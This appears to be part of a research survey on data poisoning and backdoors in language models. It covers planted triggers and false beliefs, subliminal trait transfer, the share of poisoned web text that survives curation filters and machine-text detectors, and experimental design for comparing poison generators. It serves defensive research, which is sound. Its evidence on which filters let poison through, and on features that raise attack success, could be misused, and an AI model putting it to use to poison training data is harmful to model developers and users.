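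These are very small doses. *Believe It or Not* typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a belief by fine-tuning, at least 40 times as many as Apertus has for each Pokémon fact. The corpus also contains correct facts that contradict the false ones. The German trigger appears 100 times, and 100 documents were too few to implant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor at any model size. It would therefore not be surprising if the poisoning failed, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that success at such a low dose would be particularly concerning.

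The timing also makes the test harder, because the poisoned documents appear only in the earlier part of pretraining, up to about 7 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 8.8 trillion for the larger. Each model then trained on at least 6 trillion more tokens without them and went through post-training that did nothing to reinforce the planted behaviours. Any planted behaviour that remained would be good evidence that such behaviours persist, at least when post-training doesn't oppose them.

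*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with French and English models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. All of them contain three kinds of harmless poison, including triggers for switching language and invented facts. Invented facts, like those about Harrow Quay, have no correct version in the corpus to compete with, so they make a useful contrast with the false claims about Pokémon. Godey and colleagues intend the models as a testbed for safety research and released hundreds of copies saved during training. Other researchers can use these copies to look for when a planted behaviour appears and check whether it later fades, without paying for their own pretraining run.

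## Judging the documents before any training

Reading a sample of generated documents takes far fewer resources than training a target model on them. It can catch documents that omit the claim, contradict it, repeat one another or reveal the test answers. The attack success rate can't be determined this way because it depends on the target model as well as the text.

### What a good set looks like

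Suppose a generator has written 10,000 documents about the bridge at Harrow Quay that turns once a day, at noon. The first quality to check is fidelity, the share of documents that support the intended claim. One way to check is to give a reader a single document without the universe context and ask when the bridge turns. An answer of "once a day, at noon" is a pass, "whenever a boat calls" is a contradiction, and no answer is an omission. Contradictions and omissions need separate counts because an omission only wastes text, while a contradiction works against the claim.

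Fluency is usually measured by perplexity. A scoring model reads the document and gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to a document's tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. If the last token had a probability of 1/64 instead, the perplexity would be 8, so one unlikely token can double the score of a short text. Scores from different scoring models are not comparable. A low score doesn't always indicate a good document, since a document made of stock phrases is very easy to predict.

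A simple measure of variety is distinct-2, the number of different word pairs in a set divided by the total number of word pairs. The sentences "the bridge turns at noon" and "the bridge turns at noon daily" contain nine pairs of neighbouring words, of which five are different, so distinct-2 is 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56. If the second sentence were "traffic waits while boats pass", there would be eight pairs, all different, and the score would be 1. The score falls as a set grows, because common pairs recur, so researchers should compare sets of equal size. Distinct-2 also measures only wording. Two hundred stories about a bride stuck at the bridge could score well if they used enough synonyms, so counting subjects and document types is also useful.

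Unintended claims are harder to measure because nobody can list them in advance. A reader can list every factual statement in a sample of documents and look for recurring ones that are not in the universe context. One sailing guide that invents a mooring fee probably does no harm, but if 2,000 documents mention the same fee, the target model may learn it along with the noon turn. Even if 300 randomly chosen documents contain no unintended claims, the true rate could be about 1%, or 100 documents in the whole set.

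The last quality to check is that the documents don't overlap with the test questions. Suppose one question is whether a delivery van can cross the bridge at 12:10, and one of the documents describes a van that tried. The model might then answer correctly by recalling that story instead of applying the rule. A program can find shared phrases but will miss a paraphrase, so it is safer to reserve whole subjects, such as deliveries, for the test. Anyone who selects documents should also not see the test questions, since they might favour documents that answer them.

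### A language model as judge

One person would need roughly 250 hours to read the 10,000 documents at 500 tokens each, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. The judge is given a document, the claim and a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "supports", "contradicts" and "omits", and a program counts the answers. Separate questions about fidelity and fluency are better than one overall mark, because a well-written document that gives the wrong time might still get a passing mark.

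The judge makes mistakes, and researchers can estimate how many by having people label some of the same documents. Sensitivity is the share of good documents that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad documents that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two rates to correct the judge's total with a formula from 1978:

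true share of good documents = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad documents, and the judge passes 90 of the good ones and rejects 70 of the bad. If it then passes 84% of the full set, the corrected share of good documents is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 90%. If it passes 60%, the corrected share is 50%. This judge's pass rate therefore overstates the quality of poor sets and understates that of good ones.

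For the set with 90% good documents, Lee and colleagues' method gives the corrected figure a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 100%. Almost all of this width comes from having only 200 human labels, so judging more documents would hardly narrow it. The correction also doesn't show which documents are bad. If the researcher keeps everything the judge passes, 8,100 good documents and 300 bad ones remain. This lowers the bad share from 10% to 3.6% but also discards 900 good documents.

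When most documents are good, a random sample chosen for labeling contains too few bad ones to estimate specificity well. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an extreme case in film recommendation, where the estimate for one set of recommendations rested on three labels and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Researchers can avoid this by searching for bad documents or by making some, for instance by changing noon to three o'clock in good ones.

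The human labels also have to be right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a judge with imperfect labels measures its agreement with the annotators, whose errors carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. Hiding the judge's verdict from the annotators is sensible, because they might otherwise shift their labels towards it.

Current language models can be poor at finding subtle errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a public service that feeds false text and faulty code to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training data. Three people checked 322 of its documents for invented facts, broken logic and misused programming functions, and found at least one such defect in 68%. Agreement among the three was 0.92 on a kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six language models given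 the same instructions had kappas of only 0.16 to 0.57 against the human labels. Checking one known claim about a bridge should be easier than finding any possible defect, but the result is a good reason not to leave the search for unintended claims to a model.

### When judge and generator are related

A larger Gemma model may favor documents written by a small Gemma generator when used as the judge. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open-weight families compared answers from the same four families, and no model judged its own text. The related judge gave each family's answers more support than the other three judges did, by margins ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

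Familiarity may be part of the reason. The judges gave the tokens in related models' answers a geometric mean probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim this proves that familiarity causes the effect.

Other results vary. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and on average a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested large models as judges of text from their smaller relatives, the closest match to the Gemma example. The large Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but the large Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher than the others.

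*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models' extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the design could easily have missed an effect below about 3.4 points. But all five models favoured machine-written text in general. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

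Using a judge from another family is therefore sensible, but it won't make the judge reliable at telling whether a document sounds human. These studies mostly concern preferences between answers, so the bias may be smaller when the judge only has to find the time at which a bridge turns. A different risk in that task is that related models may share gaps in knowledge. If the generator writes as though swing bridges open on request, a larger model from the same family may not flag the contradiction.

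The result of comparing two documents can also depend on which one is shown first. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for one position, but it turns many of the results into ties.

### HalfLife and the survival of text

A document can pass all these checks and still never reach a training corpus. Graf and colleagues designed a method called HalfLife to estimate how often text from outsiders survives the steps between a web page and a finished corpus. Defenders can use it to find the steps that remove poisoned text and those that let it through. It multiplies three probabilities:

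chance of inclusion = chance that a page is eligible × chance that extraction captures the text × chance that the filters keep the page

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and classed 3.4% as eligible because they carried text from outsiders. They then replaced that text in saved copies of the pages with short poisoned passages, averaging 37.5 words. The software that separates a page's main text from its menus and other clutter captured 71.9% of the passages. Of the captured pages, 28.8% passed the rules about length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Together, the filters kept 5.5%, so the full estimate is

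3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its three measured probabilities produce the lower figure. All the insertions were simulations.

The 0.13% refers to web pages in general, most of which are not eligible. A passage on an eligible page has a 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%, chance of surviving. The eligible share may be too high, because the team inferred it from saved pages and could not see protections on the sites' servers. The other two numbers are specific to one extraction program and one set of filters, from the open Dolma 3 project. Removing duplicate pages made no difference in this test.

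Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, a hosted model, revise passages over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. This is likely because the filters score whole pages, so a few dozen words have little effect on the score. This also limits what HalfLife can show about generated articles, where the filters would score the generated text alone.

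For the rewriting test mentioned earlier, Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, another hosted model, on pages that had already passed the filters:

| Poisoned text | Pages tested | What had to survive | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated prompt after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
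| Biased or false comparison | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

In the third case, 70% of the harmful answers kept their content but lost the trigger, so they could no longer train a backdoor into a model. Generators are most useful for writing free prose that states a claim, and this is also the kind of poison that this step removes least. GPT-4.1, which judged whether the claims were still present, comes from the same company as the rewriting model. If it was lenient towards text from a related model, the 65.3% would be slightly too high.

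### What the surviving text did to trained models

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisoned texts were the hand-written brand comparisons described earlier, so these results are not evidence about any generator's writing. In the test, the two rival answers were identical except that the brand names were swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the chosen brand than clean models of the same size did, when the poison was written as dialogues between a user and an assistant.

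| Parameters | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After clean fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest poison rate, the effect after pretraining grew with model size. But larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poison. The largest trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and the smallest on about 26,000. This fits Souly and colleagues' view that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the corpus. At 0.1%, the effect stayed close to 20 points at every size, so it may have reached a ceiling.

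The team also removed the dialogue labels, which a filter could easily search for. Unlabelled text, the most natural-looking format, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points after pretraining, nearly as much as the dialogues did. After fine-tuning the difference was −0.3 points, so the effect did not last at that size.

The test questions may overlap with the training texts. The main text describes 60 hand-written exchanges for each pair of brands, 40 for training and 20 for testing, but an appendix describes 20 variants that each fit three formats. If the 60 exchanges are those 20 variants in three formats, some test questions would share their content with the training texts, and memorised wording could explain part of the shift.

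### Whether filters notice whole documents

In their survey, Fendley and colleagues use "input stealthiness" to mean how well poisoned data escapes automatic and human checks, and they treat it as a separate measure of an attack. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured something close to this for complete documents. They ran the false text and code from the public service through rebuilt versions of four open curation pipelines. The service uses its own generator, so the results can't be attributed to a small open-weight model.

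The code pipeline kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Before filtering, 66.5% of the service's code documents were defective, and afterwards 65.2% still were. For prose, the share that survived depended on the pipeline:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text from the service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
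| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The comparison with unfiltered pages is unfair because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. The last row is more informative because most of the service's text imitates technical documentation. The filters removed both kinds of text because of how they looked, and none checked whether statements were true. Learned quality scores did no better. The classifier DCLM uses put 42.6% of the false text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

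Perplexity filters have a similar weakness. They discard text that is hard to predict, but the service's prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real web text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned inputs in fine-tuning data were also more predictable than clean ones, in all three datasets. A filter set to discard at most 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one dataset and none in the other two.

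Deduplication removes copies. One crawler trap that reused a small pool of pages produced 179 archived captures but only 55 distinct documents, whereas 14 captures from the poisoning service were all different. A generator that varies its documents should therefore lose few to deduplication, though one that writes near-copies could lose many.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend fact checking, which would address the actual problem. But the six models agreed only weakly with human labels, which suggests that automating it will be hard. Fact checking would also do little against claims about the bridge at Harrow Quay, because the town is invented and no reference work describes it.

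Other methods look for unusual examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test on 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean fine-tuning examples. The best method found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 63.1% of the examples it flagged were clean. A language model used as a judge did worse.

These tests used rebuilt pipelines, but some evidence suggests that such pipelines predict what happens in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a released training dataset, for output from another crawler trap. Two of the web crawls behind FineWeb had captured 36 of the trap's pages. The rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one should have survived, and they found one. The surviving page's text came from a simple statistical program and was obvious nonsense to a human reader.

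### Detectors of machine-written text

A defender might instead look for signs that a machine wrote a document, but there is little evidence on how well this works for small generators. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested how well two detectors found the machine-written passages in texts that mix human and machine writing. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of such passages found with the share of flags that are correct. The two detectors scored 0.475 and 0.453 for generators with up to 8 billion parameters, 0.903 and 0.746 for those with 8 to 30 billion, and 0.828 and 0.855 for hosted frontier models.

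The lowest group contained only 32 texts, mostly from models that were rare in the detectors' training data, so the result doesn't show that small models write more like people. That rarity alone may explain the result, in which case a detector trained on a particular small model's output might do much better. An attacker could then modify the model so that its output differed from what the detector was trained on.

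Detectors' performance also varies widely with the kind of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Binoculars, a public detector that compares the perplexities of two models, caught 72.7% of fully machine-written English text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested four public detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of the rewritten abstracts across 23 model versions, and the best of the four detectors caught 4.3%.

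False-positive rates can change just as much outside the laboratory. Visokay and colleagues set another open detector to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost no online text was machine-written. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, but its owner charges by the word. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports near-zero false-positive rates for frontier models acting as detectors, while open-weight models performed much worse. Running a frontier model on every page of a web-scale corpus would be expensive.

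### Why rare poison makes false alarms costly

When poisoned documents are rare, even a small false-positive rate means that many of the flagged documents are clean. *RAGuard* tested a classifier that read only the text of passages for retrieval. It caught 22.8% of the poisoned passages, and 85% of the passages it flagged were poisoned. But half of the passages in the test were poisoned, so these figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 4% of the clean ones.

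Now suppose that one document in 1,000 is poisoned and the classifier performs equally well. In a million documents, it would catch 228 of the 1,000 poisoned ones and flag about 40,000 clean ones, so only 0.6% of the flagged documents would be poisoned.

A detector of machine-written text has a further problem, because most machine-written text is not poison. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. Take 10 million pages, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 72% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, as their open detector did on English text. It would flag

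- 720 poisoned pages;
- about 1.73 million harmless pages with machine-written text;
- about 342,000 pages by people.

Only about one flagged page in 2,900 would be poisoned. Eliminating every error on human text would raise this only to about one in 2,400. Deleting all the flagged pages would remove a fifth of the corpus, and because the error rate is high on bilingual pages, some communities would lose much more of their writing than others.

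Published tests often leave out the false-positive rate needed for this calculation. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defences for retrieval systems, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. They also found that a defence can rely on an incidental feature of the test set. Many poisoned passages in this field begin with the exact question they target, as in Zou and colleagues' simplest attack. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that opening and changed nothing else, the share of poisoned passages that their version of RAGuard's filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A filter tested on one small generator's documents could similarly rely on that generator's most common opening sentence and miss documents from any other generator.

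Defenders can increase the share of flags that are correct by checking the riskiest sources first. If 5% of the documents from a source were poisoned, about 23% of the RAGuard classifier's flags would be correct, and a person could reasonably review them. As a step in this direction, Graf and colleagues suggest recording where each part of a page came from and filtering text from outsiders separately.

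## Judging a generator by the model trained on its documents

Documents can pass every check on their text and still teach a target model very little. The direct test of a generator is to train a model on its documents and see how the model behaves. The result also depends on the target model, the training method, the test questions and chance, so researchers have to control for these before they can attribute the result to the generator.

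### What each measure misses

Suppose the planted behaviour is a harmless stand-in, such as replying in German whenever a question mentions the ferry at Harrow Quay. The three measures that Souly and colleagues used would then be how often the model replies in German to questions that mention that ferry (attack success rate), in English to unrelated questions (clean accuracy), and in English to questions about something similar, such as the ferry in the next town (near-trigger accuracy).

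A model that always wrote German would have a perfect attack success rate, so that number means little without clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy would not detect a model that switches to German at any mention of a boat. Near-trigger accuracy would, but only if the tester included prompts about boats. Repeated details in the generator's documents make some of these errors more likely. For example, if every document about the ferry also mentions a timetable, the target model might learn to switch to German when a prompt mentions a timetable.

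These measures describe one moment in training. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor faded at different speeds under clean training depending on the data mixture used to plant it, although every version worked almost perfectly at first. One version weakened faster than another initially but was the more effective of the two after 3,000 steps. Two generators could likewise have equal scores at the end of poisoning and different scores later.

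Beliefs have no trigger, so researchers often compare the probabilities of two answers. Churina and colleagues calculate

preference = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(false answer)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer after reading the question. A negative result counts as a false belief. For the Harrow Quay bridge, "on request" can stand in for the correct answer and "at noon" for the planted one. If the model gives them probabilities of 1% and 2%, the preference is ln 0.01 − ln 0.02 = −0.69, and the model counts as believing in the noon turn. But the other 97% of the probability belongs to other answers, so the model might rarely mention noon when it writes freely. When Churina and colleagues let their models answer in their own words, typically 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither option.

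The comparison also tends to favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Adding up the log probabilities doesn't remove this bias, although Churina and colleagues write that it makes answers of different lengths comparable. Measuring the change from a clean model, as Zhang and colleagues did, largely removes it, since the clean model is biased in the same way. When comparing generators, researchers should use test answers that none of those generators wrote. Otherwise the target model may assign a higher probability to one generator's phrasing because it was trained on that generator's text.

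Scoring written answers by searching for exact words can miss successful attacks. After training on the claim that hockey players hit a ball, one of Churina and colleagues' models gave the false answer to direct and true-or-false questions. When asked for a plain yes or no, or for a structured data format, it often didn't answer in that form, so an exact search could count the reply as a failed attack. Sun and colleagues searched for their planted words this way and acknowledge that the search may miss variants, such as "Guatemalan" for "Guatemala".

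Standard benchmarks are of little help in judging a generator because they can show whether its documents damaged the target model in general, but not whether they planted the intended behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared 12 models before and after poisoning on tests of general knowledge, common sense and science. The average change was 1.0 percentage point, and the poisoned model scored higher in 16 of the 36 comparisons. Churina and colleagues found that common-sense reasoning worsened after training on false statements, but scores on alignment benchmarks hardly changed.

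### An experiment that isolates the generator

To find out whether a small open model writes worse training documents than a hosted one, a researcher could have both write about the noon bridge and keep everything else the same:

- the universe context and the list of document ideas;
- the total number of tokens;
- the target model, its clean data and its training settings;
- the places in the training order where the documents appear.

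Each generator would also write a control set from the same ideas. For a real subject, the control documents would state the truth. Harrow Quay is invented, so its control documents would come from a second universe context in which the bridge turns on request.

The control set separates the effect of the planted claim from the effect of the generator's other tendencies. Suppose a target model trained on generator A's noon documents answers "noon" to 80% of questions, and one trained on A's control documents does so 30% of the time, because A often sets scenes at lunchtime. For generator B, the figures are 75% and 10%. A has the higher attack success rate, but the planted claim adds 50 percentage points for A and 65 for B, which suggests that B conveys the claim better.

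The experiment should also repeat both the data generation and the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how preferences pass from one model to another through generated data. They found that the random seed used to generate the data affected the outcome much more than the training seed. Each generator should therefore write several complete sets. If three generators each write three noon sets and three control sets, that makes 18 sets, and training three times on each takes 54 runs.

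Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about half an hour each on one H100, so 54 of them would take about 27 hours and cost about $54 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. At Tice and colleagues' scale, where each pretraining run cost about $40,000, the same design would cost about $2.16 million.

If the researcher removes the small model's bad drafts and asks for replacements, the experiment compares two pipelines instead of two generators. Unfiltered drafts are useful for comparing how well each model writes, and filtered drafts for comparing what a researcher would get in practice. The filtered comparison should also include how many drafts each generator needed.

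The length of a poisoned text and the position of its main point can also affect attack success. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4o wrote the poisoned poems and stories, the average attack success rate fell from 33.7% for texts of about 100 words to 11.4% for texts of about 1,000. With one target model and the longest texts, moving the planted year into the first fifth of each poisoned text raised success from 13.2% to 45.6%. A generator that puts the main point in the opening sentence might therefore score higher than one that writes better but puts it at the end. A researcher who considers such advantages incidental should use the same length and position for both generators.

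Of the studies described so far, *Phantom Transfer* comes closest to this design. It used two generators, the small open Gemma-3-12B and the hosted GPT-4.1. Both replied to the same public set of 52,000 instructions, with a hidden instruction to feel warmly about a subject such as the United Kingdom. The researchers discarded replies that referred to the subject. They then trained the same four target models on each generator's replies and compared them with models trained on clean replies, which a generator wrote without the hidden instruction. To measure success, they asked each model about its favourite thing in a given category, wording the question 50 ways.

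Both generators worked with nearly every target model and subject. The clearest difference was that replies from Gemma, the small open model, could make target models favour Stalin, while replies from the hosted GPT-4.1 could not. The researchers suspect that GPT-4.1 was too well aligned to take on the role. If so, the failure is not evidence about how well it writes.

The experiment leaves out several parts of the isolating design. The researchers had the resources to test statistical significance only by pooling many runs, so they can't show that the two generators differ on any one subject. Filtering could also have removed different replies from each generator's data. Most importantly, the replies passed on a preference for something they never mentioned, whereas documents about the bridge have to state a claim clearly and consistently. Zou and colleagues compared how well generators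 state false claims, but they used the texts for retrieval and didn't train a model on them. Tice and colleagues trained on text from several generators but pooled it.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that a model trained on generator A's documents shows the planted behaviour on 60% of 300 test prompts, and a model trained on B's does so on 70%. The standard error of the difference is

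√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 300 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 300) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference, so it runs from about 2 to 18 points. The interval excludes zero, so B appears to be better.

This calculation treats the prompts as the only source of random variation. It supports a conclusion about these two trained models, but the researcher wants one about the generators, and repeating either run with new documents would change its score. When Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with three random seeds, the median spread between seeds was 5.1 points, and in one case the spread was 16.2. The table assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between runs.

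| Design | 95% interval for the 10-point difference |
|---|---|
| One run per generator, 300 prompts, variation between runs ignored | 2 to 18 |
| One run per generator, 300 prompts | −6 to 26 |
| One run per generator, unlimited prompts | −4 to 24 |
| Five runs per generator, the same 300 prompts | 0.2 to 20 |

If each generator gets only one training run, no number of prompts would settle the comparison. Five runs each are just about enough, and even that is optimistic, because the researcher would have to estimate the variation between runs from so few.

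Using the same prompts for both models can narrow the first interval, though it doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose both models show the behaviour on 165 prompts, only B's model shows it on 45, only A's model shows it on 15, and neither shows it on the other 75. The totals are still 60% and 70%, but the interval for the difference is now about 5 to 15 points, because prompts that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

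Fewer questions widen the interval. With 50 questions, as in *Phantom Transfer*, the interval for the difference between 60% and 70% would run from −9 to 29 points, before counting variation between runs. That is precise enough to show that an attack works when the clean models score near zero, which was the study's purpose, but not to rank two generators that both succeed.

Generating many answers to each question helps less than the total number of answers suggests. Nief and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions. Those 5,000 answers give a precise score for the 50 questions, but they are not equivalent to answers to 5,000 different questions.

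### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A generator can pass a trait to a target model through text that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as Nief and colleagues describe it, researchers tell the generator that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then train a target model on the remaining sequences and ask for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the cat.

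If two target models differ after training on documents about a bridge from different generators, the cause could be what the documents say about the bridge or something else about the models that wrote them, which makes the generators harder to compare. For example, an uncensored generator might make the target model more willing to answer harmful questions even if it wrote only council minutes. No experiment described here has tested that possibility, but the control sets would reveal such an effect.

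The original experiments suggested that the generator and the target had to share a base model. According to *Phantom Transfer*, the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. One explanation is that each model's parameters happen to link certain numbers with certain animals, so a copy of the same model would learn the preference along with the numbers, but a model with different links would not. If this explanation is right, the riskiest arrangement is to use the same small model as generator and target, which a researcher with one graphics processor might well do.

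Nief and colleagues found that the effect is also fragile. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank, r:

new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here A and B are narrow matrices and α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

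Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a copy that favored wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9% when the test left out the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) used in training.

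The title of their paper calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact, which is fair for these open models and number sequences. It may not be true of the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Phantom Transfer* shows that the confound does not require a shared base model when the generator writes ordinary language. Preferences passed from Gemma to GPT-4.1 and to models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Neither filtering nor paraphrasing the data reliably removed the effect. The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. Consistent with this explanation, replies to open-ended requests, which leave more room for style, transmitted a preference much better than replies to narrower ones.

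How openly the text expressed a preference was a poor guide to its effect. In a further test, the researchers produced a preference by altering the generator's internal activity instead of asking for it, and kept replies that expressed it openly. These replies usually worked less well than the subtle ones, a result the researchers call confusing. A judge that scores documents by how strongly they make a point could therefore rank two sets in the wrong order.

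In these experiments the trait came from the generator's instructions rather than from a permanent property of the model. A control set protects against this effect only if its instructions are the same apart from the claim. If the generator is told to write persuasively for the noon documents and neutrally for the control documents, the target models may differ in more than their beliefs about the bridge. Repeating the experiment with a target model from another family is a sensible further check, although *Phantom Transfer* suggests it won't remove every such effect.

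### Training can matter more than the text

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and tested 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, each in 16 configurations. On a poem-writing task, 11 of the models each inserted the planted word in more than 70% of outputs in their most vulnerable configuration, while Mistral-7B reached 57.1%. The average over all configurations was lower, at 38.8% on the poem-writing task and 22.0% and 12.3% on two story-writing tasks.

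All of those results come from models trained with LoRA. When Sun and colleagues trained every parameter of three of the models instead, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They argue that LoRA concentrates the influence of the poisoned examples, while full fine-tuning spreads it out. The difference could also come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for full fine-tuning. Either way, a researcher who tested a generator only with full fine-tuning could have dismissed documents that worked well with LoRA.

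Success also depended heavily on a setting that seems minor, whether the models were trained to predict the instructions as well as the replies. In the main experiments, they were trained to predict only the replies. When Sun and colleagues trained three models to predict both, average success fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. Differences this large between training methods could easily exceed the difference between two competent generators, so success rates from separate studies don't show which generator is better.

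### The size of the target model

The target model's size also has to stay the same, and the evidence about its effect looks contradictory. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used training sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, and measured how much each model's score for bad behaviour rose. The poisoned examples were unsafe answers from a public dataset, politically slanted answers from the hosted model Claude 3, and insecure code from an earlier study of backdoors.

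In a regression that compared models within the same family, larger models learned significantly more from the unsafe answers (p = 0.001) and the slanted ones (p = 0.022). The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.129). If the regression uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.15 to the score for unsafe answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this increase may reflect larger models' ability to write better answers, because the scoring rewarded answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant.

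Later work has sometimes overstated these findings. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) write in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but this was the one result that fell short of significance. In their own experiment, which used poisoned text from GPT-4o, they found a stronger effect in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 1-billion-parameter one, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

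Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant relationship between size and success across 864 configurations. Much of the disagreement seems to come from comparing different families. Arranging their average results on the poem task by family gives a pattern close to Bowen and colleagues':

| Family | Average attack success rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
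| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |

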